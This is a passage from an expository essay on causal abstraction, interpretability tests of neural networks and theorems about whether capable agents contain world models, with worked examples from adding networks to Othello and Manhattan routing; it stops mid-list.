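Each side of the equation is a way to predict the temperature and pressure after heating. On the left, the physicist represents heating as a change in the motions of all the molecules, works out the result, and then calculates the temperature and pressure. On the right, she translates the heating into an intervention on the simple model and uses that model to predict them. The models match if she always gets the same answer whether she intervenes before or after mapping to the simple model. Mathematicians then say that the diagram of the two calculations commutes.

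The mapping ω must also meet two conditions. Every intervention on the simple model must have at least one counterpart in the detailed model. And if one intervention extends another, as removing two light bulbs extends removing one of them, their counterparts must be related in the same way.

*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) points out that ω is a separate mapping, which someone has to find in addition to τ. In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern criticised exact transformations and offered their own definitions, in which τ determines ω. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) restates these definitions. Under them, fixing some low-level variables counts as fixing a high-level variable only if the states still possible in the detailed model translate into exactly the states still possible in the simple one. A "constructive"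 abstraction also sorts the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, and ignores any left over.

### A network that adds three numbers

Suppose a researcher suspects that a small neural network adds three numbers in two steps. Her algorithm is

S = x + y, and then T = S + z.

Checking the totals cannot confirm this, since a network could get them right by adding in another order. Atticus Geiger and others therefore use interchange interventions, which copy an internal value from one run into another. The researcher runs the algorithm on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, (4, 5, 7). On the source input, S is 9. Copying that 9 into the base run makes the algorithm return 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. If the network works in the same way, copying the corresponding part of its state should also make it return 12.

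Here are three networks that all add correctly, each with two hidden units between its inputs and its output:

| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | Result of copying unit 1 | Result of copying unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | x + y | z | unit 1 + unit 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Mixed | x + y + 3z | x + y − z | (unit 1 + unit 2) / 2 | 15 | 7 |
| Reversed | x | y + z | unit 1 + unit 2 | 9 | 13 |

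The plain network matches the algorithm. τ maps the value of unit 1 to S, and ω pairs "set unit 1 to 9" with "set S to 9". The match holds for any pair of inputs, because copying unit 1's value from the source run into the base run always gives an output of the source's x + y plus the base's z.

A combination of the mixed network's units corresponds to x + y, though no single unit does. Let s be (unit 1 + 3 × unit 2) / 4 and r be (unit 1 − unit 2) / 4, so that s always equals x + y and r always equals z. On the base input the units hold 12 and 0, so s and r are both 3. The researcher replaces s with 9, its value on the source input, and keeps r at 3. Converting back puts 18 in unit 1 and 6 in unit 2, and the network outputs 12. Researchers call the function that recombines the units an alignment map.

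The reversed network fails with every map. The inputs (4, 5, 7) and (4, 7, 5) both put 4 in unit 1 and 12 in unit 2, but x + y is 9 for the first and 11 for the second, so these units don't determine x + y, which the algorithm uses. The criterion can therefore distinguish between networks that always give the same answers.

With larger networks, researchers usually train the alignment map on many pairs of inputs, a method called distributed alignment search. They then report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new trials in which the altered network gives the same answer as the altered algorithm. One test case, from animal psychology, is to judge whether two pairs of items show the same relation, such as two matching pairs or two mismatched ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recount that earlier work could not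 match a trained network's neurons directly with the obvious algorithm, which judges each pair and then compares the judgments. Rotating the space of the neurons' values was enough to reveal a match.

### Neither side is the outside world

These criteria compare a network with a researcher's algorithm. A perfect score means that the network adds in the order the algorithm specifies, whether the numbers are counts of deer or come from a random number generator. Geiger and colleagues describe implementing an algorithm as a relation between "two abstract objects, namely causal models", and they hold that any precise claim about a brain has to start from a causal model of that brain. The definition claim is therefore correct for this family of criteria. Networks are an easier case than brains because researchers have the equations and can set any unit to any value.

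Suppose a network forecasts the size of the deer herd, and interchange interventions show that it keeps separate values for births and deaths and combines them as the biologist's equation does. That tells us how the network computes its forecast, but the council needs to know whether the equation also predicts the herd's size when contraceptives lower the birth rate. Halving a value inside the network can't answer that because it doesn't change the actual herd.

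Rubenstein and colleagues call a model "rooted in reality" when its interventions correspond to things someone could physically do, at least in principle. Setting the variable "bulb 1 is lit" to 0, for example, corresponds to flipping a switch or unscrewing the bulb. If a detailed model is rooted in reality, so is any exact transformation of it, because each of the transformed model's interventions has a counterpart in the detailed model. Exact transformations can be combined, so this holds along a chain of any length. But a match between two models can't connect them to the world unless one of them is already connected. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. Likewise, a made-up model of deer would match its own copy perfectly.

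### Which actions count as interventions

Connecting a model to reality requires deciding which actions correspond to which interventions, and that decision can make a causal claim empty. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B. She tells Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A will vary as usual. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A is stuck at 1. Sofia says that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries again, the results match her prediction, and she declares that she was right.

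An engineer could defend a bad model of the office in the same way. If her model implies that shutting the door doesn't affect the corridor light, but the light goes out when someone shuts the door, she can say that person must also have touched the switch.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this isn't just a matter of Sofia's stubbornness. Consider four rules for deciding when an action counts as an intervention in a model:

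1. If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
3. Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
4. An action that creates dependencies the model's graph does not allow counts as no intervention at all.

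Each rule sounds reasonable alone, but together they prevent any experiment from refuting a model that fits the data from before anyone intervened. Suppose an action counts as intervention d, but its results differ from those the model predicts for d. By rule 4 the results fit the graph, so the model contains another intervention, b, perhaps a very contrived one, for which it predicts exactly these results. Once b is under consideration, the action counts as b by rule 1 and still counts as d by rule 3, which rule 2 forbids. So an action can count as d only if its results match the prediction for d.

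Avoiding this problem requires giving up one of the rules. For example, the paper considers counting only "perfect" interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes. Experiments can then refute a model, but the rule can also rule out a model that describes the results correctly. This can happen when an action cuts one variable off from its causes but only changes how another responds to its causes.

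In a laboratory, a written protocol usually sets this restriction. The engineer can specify "pull the door shut by its handle and touch nothing else" before anyone looks at the light. Jørgensen and colleagues think that successful science often relies on such restrictions without stating them, and that an observation refutes a causal model only relative to them. An objector can fairly claim this as support. But the engineer chooses only the protocol, so if she has written it down beforehand and the light goes out anyway, that result counts against her model.

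### Any network, any algorithm

Inside a network, the corresponding freedom lies in the alignment map. The mixed network needed only a linear map, which multiplies the units by fixed numbers and adds the results. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires linearity, and Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if researchers allow any invertible map. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs it, given five assumptions:

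1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same state in any layer of the network.
3. From every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The reversed network violates assumption 2, which is why no map could work for it. Larger networks usually lose less information. The paper proves that a transformer with random weights, the type of network behind most language models, satisfies assumption 2 with probability 1, ignoring rounding. Assumption 3 can fail in theory, but the paper argues that it seems to hold in practice.

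In the proof, the map does most of the computation. Every input produces a different state, so the map can recover the input from the state, as a look-up table would. It can then calculate whatever value the algorithm needs and store it in one coordinate. After the researcher replaces that value, the map converts the result into a state that produces the answer the algorithm requires. Assumption 3 guarantees that such a state exists. As in Newman's theorem, someone free to choose any mapping can always find a match, but here the match must also hold under interventions.

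The experiments are more worrying than the theorem. Networks trained on the puzzle about pairs gave the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. With linear maps, the algorithm's variables were much harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones, so a researcher might conclude that the network had used them early on. With nonlinear maps, this difference disappeared. The most complex maps also reached over 80 per cent interchange accuracy on untrained networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50 per cent because the answer is yes or no.

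Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names and picks one. Only models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, yet nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent on randomly weighted models of every size.

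A model with random weights can't complete the sentence, so it violates assumption 5 and the theorem does not cover it. The map must have supplied most of what the model lacked. These scores come from sentences held out of training, so the maps had not just memorised individual examples. But the maps scored badly on test sentences with names that had never appeared in training.

### Are the limits on mappings principled?

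The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. A critic will ask what justifies this limit, other than that it gives sensible results.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and do not redefine implementation to avoid it. On their view, a network that matches an algorithm under some map does implement it, because the map specifies exactly how to control the network as if it were running the algorithm. They compare the theorem with results that let researchers infer an internal model from an agent's successful behaviour. But an algorithm that a network implements in this minimal sense may explain very little about the network. Researchers want explanations they can use to predict what a system will do with inputs they haven't tried.

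Their example is a child who solves the puzzle about pairs with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. If she judges each pair and then compares the judgments, she should also be able to solve a version with arrows that point up or down. If she fails, that algorithm did not describe her ability, however well it matched her earlier answers. Similarly, a map that finds a network's "same" variable should keep finding it when the inputs change. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

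This is a good standard because the result depends on the network. The maps for the Pythia models with random weights would presumably fail it, since they did poorly with new names. Geiger and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that the maps in the theorem are strikingly hard to find in practice. That fits the results for one algorithm, which copies the first item and stayed near 50 per cent under every kind of map, but not the scores of 80 and 100 per cent on untrained networks.

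Linearity is a hypothesis about how networks store information. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable nonlinearly, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store variables this way. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reports that in realistic settings the directions that represent a concept rarely line up perfectly. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) omits further limits on the intervention mapping from its definition because it holds that they must come from the context.

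*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can produce a false match. In a fourth adding network, unit 1 holds x + y + z and goes straight to the output, while unit 2 holds x + y but nothing later in the network uses it. A researcher defines s as unit 2 and r as unit 1 minus unit 2, so that s and r again equal x + y and z. On the base input the units hold 6 and 3, so r is 3. Copying s = 9 from the source and converting back puts 9 in unit 2 and 12 in unit 1. The output is 12, as the algorithm requires, and the same calculation works for every pair of inputs. Yet the network never uses x + y to reach its total, and deleting unit 2 would not change any of its answers.

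The map connects a unit that carries information to a unit that controls the output, although the network does not. *Parasite Features* calls the result a parasite feature and proves that one is available whenever a network has two suitable directions of this kind and its states are well enough separated along them. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter assumptions.

The paper also finds a plausible parasite in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers correctly 99.1 per cent of the time. In 27 + 64 the ones add up to 11, so a person carries 1. If the model has a "carry" variable, copying its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers often got this effect with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, including on sums they had not used for training. But when they removed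 the two dimensions the map relied on, the model still got 98.8 per cent of its sums right, compared with about 99.1 per cent when they removed random pairs of dimensions. The supposed carry variable therefore seems to matter little to the model's addition, although the paper notes that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

So neither linearity nor success on new examples of the same kind is enough. Researchers choose the limits on mappings, and no theorem establishes which choice is right, but they can choose for good reasons and then find out that they were wrong. They can fix the class of maps in advance, run the same search on an untrained network for comparison, try inputs of a new kind, and remove the parts that the map uses. The results of these checks depend on the network, even though the researcher chooses which ones to run.

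### Choosing the variables

Someone also has to choose the variables in a causal model. Joseph Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock have discussed how far causal judgments depend on that choice. A critic could argue that if people choose the variables, and the variables determine what counts as an intervention, then people's choices determine whether a model is accurate.

Rubenstein and colleagues use a medical case that tests this argument. Researchers once treated total cholesterol in the blood as a cause of heart disease, and assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced the disease. According to the current consensus, total cholesterol combines LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective.

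Suppose one diet raises LDL and another raises HDL by the same amount. The diets are the same intervention in a model whose only blood variable is total cholesterol, but different interventions in a model with separate variables for LDL and HDL. To that extent the critic is right, since the choice of variables determines whether there is one intervention or two. Under the causal criterion, there is no exact transformation from the model with LDL and HDL to the model with total cholesterol, because a single intervention on total cholesterol would need to have two incompatible outcomes.

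But the choice of variables does not determine what happens to the patients. People on the LDL diet get more heart disease whether their doctors record one number or two. The conflicting experiments gave researchers a reason to change their variables, which would be hard to explain if a model's accuracy depended only on the modeller's choices.

Other changes of variable make no such difference. A doctor could record total cholesterol and the share that is LDL, then recover both original numbers from these. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) restates the general result that an invertible change of variables, together with the corresponding change of interventions, is always an exact transformation. The two descriptions therefore give the same predictions for every diet. An intervention such as raising HDL alone may be harder to describe in the new terms, because it changes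 both of the doctor's numbers.

None of this refutes the checking claim, since researchers know about LDL only through blood tests and medical records. But the case does give a reason to doubt the truth claim, because choosing total cholesterol let researchers model the two diets as the same intervention without making the diets' effects the same.

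## Theorems that capable agents carry an accurate model

An engineer might hope to do without a floor plan. If a robot can carry out almost any task she sets it in the office, perhaps it must have an accurate model of the office. Several theorems seem to support this inference.

The oldest of these theorems is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the proof shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and that the response may be the same in every state. For example, a heater that is always off would count as a model of any room that needs no heating.

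Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result about agents that make good decisions even after their surroundings change in known ways. The changes are interventions that alter a variable without reference to the others, and random mixtures of such interventions. If the agent's expected score stays within δ of the best possible score after every such change, then for almost all decision problems of the kind they study, its decisions alone determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the score. For small δ, the model's error grows in proportion to δ.

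Suppose a system labels patients as ill or healthy without seeing any symptoms, and scores a point for each correct label. It should say "ill" whenever more than half the patients are ill. A researcher tells it that someone has infected a random fraction q of the patients, tries different values of q, and finds that it switches from "healthy" to "ill" at q = 0.375. The researcher can then work out the system's estimate p of the share who were already ill, without asking for it: 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2.

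The 2024 theorem doesn't cover tasks in which the agent's decisions affect its score by changing its surroundings, so it doesn't apply to a robot that moves around an office.

### Betting on a door

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents that act over many steps. They describe the environment as a controlled Markov process, which consists of a list of states, a list of actions and a table of transition probabilities. The entry P gives the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The theorem assumes that:

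1. the lists are finite, with at least two actions;
2. the next state depends only on the present state and action;
3. the probabilities never change;
4. the agent can get from any state to any other;
5. the agent always sees the present state, and its choices involve no randomness.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen at some point and then turning on the dishwasher at the next step. It may also offer a choice between sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The theorem is that anyone who can query such an agent about goals can work out an estimate P̂ of each entry in the table, with

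|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 when n = 11 and about 0.07 when n = 101.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an office door opens 70 per cent of the time when the robot pushes it. The researcher sets the robot a goal that requires it to either flash its light or beep, and then push the door ten times. If it flashes, it meets the goal when the door opens at most k times. If it beeps, it meets the goal when the door opens more than k times. The robot's first action therefore shows which bet it has taken.

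| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | beep |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | beep |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | flash |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | flash |

The best choice changes at k = 7, so the researcher estimates the probability as 7/10. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because at k = 6 and k = 7 the worse bet is well over 10 per cent worse. This goal has a depth of 21, one for the signal and two for each push. More pushes give a finer estimate, so the bound shrinks as n grows.

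### What the bound allows

Long goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 on goals of depth 1,001 has about the same guarantee as one with δ = 0.1 on goals of depth 101. But the bound is weak for rare events, such as rare accidents. If P = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.015, so the agent may treat something that happens one time in a hundred as if it never happens.

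Agents that care only about the next step don't need a model. They only need to know which action is best for each immediate goal. Richens and colleagues prove that we cannot infer a bound on any single transition probability from the behaviour of such an agent, even an optimal one. For example, if pushing and pulling a door work equally often, an agent that always pushes is optimal whether they work 10 per cent or 90 per cent of the time.

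The theorem shows that an agent "contains" a model in the weak sense that the information is present in its choices. Richens and colleagues say that this does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. A robot with a huge look-up table of the right first action for every goal would also contain a model in this sense. Still, unlike the trained maps that found an algorithm in networks with random weights, the extraction method is the same for every agent, so it cannot supply knowledge that the agent lacks.

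To test this extraction method, the researchers generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. They used a simplified version of the method, with ten agents for each amount of training. As the bets grew longer, the average error fell from 0.171 to 0.155 for agents with 500 steps of experience, and from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents with 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them, but the estimates were still often good.

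However, these agents had explicit world models, which they learned from experience and used to choose their bets. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour, but it is not evidence that agents built without models acquire them. The errors also stopped falling once the bets were long enough, presumably because the remaining error came from the agents' own models.

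### The table or the office

The bound compares P̂, an entry in a table that comes from the agent, with P, an entry in a table over states that a theorist listed. The premise that the agent succeeds does not obviously change this, because the theorem defines the agent's chance of success using the theorist's table. On this reading, the theorem also compares one model with another. If a policy is good according to R, then the model M that someone extracts from it is close to R, and this would be true even if there were no offices.

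Richens and colleagues aim to recover the environment's actual dynamics. They contrast their theorem with older results, such as Leonard Savage's, which assign beliefs to an agent from its choices but imply nothing about whether those beliefs are correct. But they also note that the theorem still holds if one replaces its premise with the assumption that the agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own model*. The method then returns the agent's own model, whether or not it is accurate.

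Suppose a robot wrongly believes that the door opens only 20 per cent of the time. It will switch bets at k = 2, and the researcher will estimate 0.2. The method cannot reveal the mistake because its only input is the robot's choices. The mistake shows up in the results of the bets. Offered the bet with k = 4, the robot will choose "at most four openings" and win about 5 per cent of the time, when the other choice would have won 95 per cent.

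The other reading is based on the fact that whether the robot wins a bet depends on the door, not on anyone's table. An engineer can count the wins, and since no agent can win more than all its bets, a robot that wins a share f of them has a failure rate of at most 1 − f. Even on the most evenly balanced bets, the best agent wins at least half the time. If the robot also wins at least half the time, the engineer can set δ at 0.5. With n = 101, the theorem then guarantees an error of at most 0.1, whatever the door's true probability is. She can reach this conclusion about the door without getting a value for P from anyone else.

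That is an advantage over the floor plan, whose measurements she had to take on trust, but the checking claim still applies. Each of these bets involves fifty pushes, so to count the wins she has to record how often the door opens, and she could estimate P directly from that record. The successes and the measurements are the same events here, so this case doesn't support the pragmatist view that success connects people to the world better than measurement does. She saves work only if she assumes that a robot that has succeeded at other goals would also succeed at these, an assumption that may be reasonable but that the theorem does not support.

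The engineer still relies on a description of the office, because she has to assume that it is the kind of process the theorem covers. Suppose a push opens the door 90 per cent of the time on dry days and 10 per cent on damp ones, half the days are damp, and the list of states leaves out the weather. If the robot finishes each bet within a day, fifty pushes will open the door about 45 times or about 5 times. For any k between about 12 and 38, both bets then win about half the time. A perfectly competent robot could switch from one bet to the other at any k in that range, so the estimated probability could be anything from 0.24 to 0.76. The average over all days is 0.5, so the error could be as large as 0.26, whereas the bound for δ = 0.1 and goals of this depth was 0.07.

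So the second reading is available only to someone who asserts that the office has these states and that its probabilities depend on nothing else. An engineer who asserts this claims less than one who relies on a floor plan, because she commits to the form of the table and not to its entries. But the door's behavior can make the assertion false, as it does when the probabilities also depend on the weather.

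### When the agent cannot see the states

Real robots rarely see the whole state of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and may choose at random. The result holds even for a robot with a dead camera, to which every room looks the same. The goals have no deadline, so after placing its bet the robot can meet them by wandering at random until it has pushed the door often enough. Only the bet requires knowledge, because to bet well the robot has to know how often the door opens.

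The bound is looser, at about 0.12 instead of 0.07 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and fifty pushes. The failure rate must also be below 0.5, since an agent that tosses a coin before every bet always does at least half as well as the best agent.

Cifuentes finds the result somewhat counterintuitive and attributes it to how the goals are phrased. The goals are about the real states, which the robot cannot see, so it can meet a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals were about what the robot observes, the robot with the dead camera could be optimal whatever the transition probabilities were, and nobody could recover them from its choices. The theorem therefore guarantees accuracy about the door only when someone who can tell whether the door opened judges the robot's bets. The robot probably could not learn to bet well without reports from such a person.

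Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, starts from observations instead. Different hidden processes can produce the same observable behaviour, so good performance does not in general reveal the hidden transition table. It does require a memory that separates histories when they call for different bets about future observations. This does not contradict Cifuentes, because the two results are about different goals. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this sort can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

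For environments that the agent fully observes, Nayebi also replaces the worst failure rate with an average over the bets. This premise is more realistic, because the agents in the 2025 experiment all failed completely at some goals. But the guarantee is weaker, because lengthening the goals no longer compensates for failures. With an average failure rate of 0.1, the bound on the average error stays above 0.1 however long the goals are.

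Even a perfect transition table does not answer every causal question. If choosing an action counts as an intervention, the table gives the effect of each action. But if pushing and pulling each open a door half the time, the table does not show whether pulling would have worked when pushing failed. It might always have worked, or never, and Nayebi proves that even an agent that is optimal on all the bets need not reveal which.

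### Which model of the environment?

These theorems treat "the model of the environment" as a single thing. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, show that the phrase is ambiguous. They distinguish three things that someone might want to predict:

- what the agent will observe, given any sequence of actions (the environment);
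- what the agent will do, given any sequence of observations (the agent);
- what actions and observations will actually occur when the two interact (the joint system).

Each of these has a smallest model that predicts as well as possible. In this model, two histories count as the same state whenever they lead to the same predictions. The three models can have different states, because two histories may lead to the same predictions about observations but different predictions about actions.

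Their example is an environment with one hidden bit. The action "reset" sets the bit to 0 or 1 at random, and "hold" leaves it alone. After each action the agent gets a reading of the bit that is right, say, 80 per cent of the time. After a reset and a reading of 1, the chance that the bit is 1 is 0.80. If the agent holds and reads 1 again, the chance rises to 0.94, and after a third reading of 1 it is 0.985. Every further hold can produce a new probability, and each probability leads to a slightly different prediction of the next reading, so the smallest model of the environment has infinitely many states.

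Now suppose a simple controller chooses the actions and always resets after one or two holds, so only a few of these values ever come up. The smallest model of the joint system has five states. Baltieri and colleagues also define a model of the environment restricted to actions that the controller might take. It has six states, one of which is reserved for actions the controller would never take.

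So there are three defensible counts of this environment's states. A theorist who writes down the hidden process needs two, a model that predicts readings under any actions needs infinitely many, and a model that covers only what this controller does needs five plus the extra one. An evaluator who says that an agent has an accurate model of its environment might mean any of these.

This makes it hard to report accuracy as a single number. But each of the three models answers a different question, and the readings show whether its predictions are right, so accuracy is not a matter of agreement among models. The difference between the models matters most when an agent's behaviour changes. An evaluator who has only recorded the controller at work can confirm the restricted model in every detail. If a software update then makes the controller hold a third time, that model does not predict what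 the controller will read.

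## Experiments in worlds whose rules are known

An evaluator who wrote the controller's world herself could rerun the program and make the controller hold a third time. Many researchers therefore test world models in synthetic worlds. They write a generator, such as a program that plays a board game by its rules, train a neural network on the sequences it produces, and compare what the network learned with the rules, which serve as the reference. Unlike a floor plan, the rules can't be out of date, because the program followed them to produce every sequence.

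Researchers make the comparison in several ways. They train a small model, called a probe, to predict a fact about the world from the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. The fact might be what is on a square of the board. They also edit some of the activations to see whether the output changes as the rules require. Behavioural tests use only the output. These methods often give conflicting results for the same network.

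### Reading a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and flip any enemy discs they trap. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained transformers on lists of moves without showing them a board. One network learned from championship games and another from synthetic games of random legal moves. Both learned to predict mostly legal moves.

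The researchers could recover most of the board from the activations with a nonlinear probe, but a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, did much worse. They then edited the activations until the probe decoded a different disc on some square. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is better evidence than the probe alone, since a network can contain information it doesn't use.

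Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that linear probes work well after all if they predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. However, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis that found that the Othello network's world model was fragmented, and warns that probes can wrongly indicate that an implicit world model is sound.

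### Two routes to the same corner

The most common behavioural test checks whether the network's preferred next move is legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, prove that a network has recovered the rules if and only if it always allows exactly the legal next moves. But a network that almost always picks a legal move may have learned almost nothing. In one of their examples, players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

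The proposed tests apply to worlds with a finite list of states and a table giving the next state for each move. In such a world, two sequences of moves that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations, while two that lead to different states must differ in at least one continuation, which may be many moves long.

Take four junctions at the corners of a city block, with two-way streets along its sides. U-turns are legal.

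| Junction | Legal next turns |
|---|---|
| North-west | east, south |
| North-east | west, south |
| South-west | north, east |
| South-east | north, west |

Suppose the drivers in the training data never turned straight back, and a network has learned their habit. From the north-west corner, the routes "east, south" and "south, east" both lead to the south-east corner. After "east, south" the network predicts only "west", and after "south, east" it predicts only "north". Both predictions are legal, so it passes the next-move test. A probe might also find the right junction every time.

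But the rules allow both turns whichever way the driver came. Because the network accepts "west" after one route and rejects it after the other, this pair of routes scores 0 on the same-state test. The pair would score 1 only if the network accepted the same continuations, of any length, after both routes. The paper calls the average score "compression precision".

A companion test compares routes that lead to different places. The route "east" leads to the north-east corner and the route "south" leads to the south-west corner. West and south are both legal turns at the north-east corner, but neither is legal at the south-west corner. The network accepts "south" after the route "east" and rejects it after the route "south", but it rejects "west" after both. Its answers reflect one of the two real differences, so its recall is 0.5. They show no false differences, so its precision is 1.

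Trained networks give every turn at least a tiny probability, so the researchers had to decide when a network "accepts" a turn. They counted a turn as accepted if its probability was above 0.01, and also tried other rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* considers such thresholds sensitive and offers a test that uses adversarial sequences instead.

### Manhattan without a map

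Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of turns. Some transformers learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some from random walks. In the last column, the researchers replaced the transformer's choice with a random legal turn 10 per cent of the time.

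| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same-state test | Recall of real differences | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Shortest after random changes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks are excellent by the usual tests. An untrained transformer got 0.03 on the next-turn test and 0.10 with the probe, so the three networks' high scores came from training. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time between pairs of places it had not trained on. Yet it passed the same-state test for only one pair in ten, and when detours were introduced at 1 per cent of turns, its share of valid routes fell from 0.99 to 0.69.

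The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. Their algorithm used real streets and added others only when a direction required them. The resulting map has streets that run in impossible directions and pass over other streets. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct directions at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from these was much closer to the real map of Manhattan, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

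The network's failure to recover easily from detours is less surprising than it looks, because it was trained only on shortest routes. Those contain no wrong turns, so a detour takes it outside its training data. Someone with a street map, though, would recover easily.

The random-walk network is harder to judge because it failed the same-state test half the time, yet 97 per cent of its routes were still valid with detours on half of all turns. With detours on 75 per cent of turns, 74 per cent of its routes were valid, or 51 per cent if each detour was the legal turn it had ranked lowest. The strictness of the test may partly explain the difference, because a pair fails if a single continuation is just above the threshold after one route and just below it after the other. A low score therefore shows that the network departs from the rules, but the departure may not matter to a driver.

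The same paper also examined the two Othello networks, which had scored about equally on the older tests. The network trained on synthetic games did well on the new tests, but the championship network usually failed to treat two openings alike when they led to the same board. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, the synthetic-game network still played almost perfectly, while the championship network failed immediately. Random data seem to help in both worlds, presumably because expert players and sensible drivers cover only a small part of what the rules allow.

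### Beliefs in place of states

In Othello the moves determine the board, so a network could in principle always work out the state. When the generator involves hidden states and chance, an observer can at best assign probabilities to the states, like the 0.80, 0.94 and 0.985 for the hidden bit after successive readings of 1. Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) asked whether transformers represent these probabilities.

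Researchers trained transformers on hidden Markov models, in which each hidden state has fixed probabilities of emitting various symbols and of moving to other states. With three hidden states, a belief about the current state is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. An ideal observer who knows the generator updates this belief by Bayes' rule after each symbol. For one of the processes they used, the points this observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to the ideal beliefs, and the mapped activations showed the same fractal.

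Another of their processes has distinct beliefs that imply the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The activations distinguished these beliefs, although the network was trained only to predict the next symbol. This experiment compares the activations with what someone who knew the rules would believe, rather than with the hidden state or the rules themselves. That is a fairer standard for a network that never sees the state. As with other probes, though, the fit does not show that the network uses the belief to predict.

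### Orbits without forces

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and could predict them well. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits makes the same advance. (A foundation model is one that people train broadly and then adapt to many tasks.)

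A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving under Newton's laws to predict their next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. It also generated long orbits accurately.

Their test, the inductive bias probe, is behavioural despite its name. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to fill gaps in its data in one way and not another. The procedure is:

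1. Make up a small dataset whose answers depend only on the true state. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
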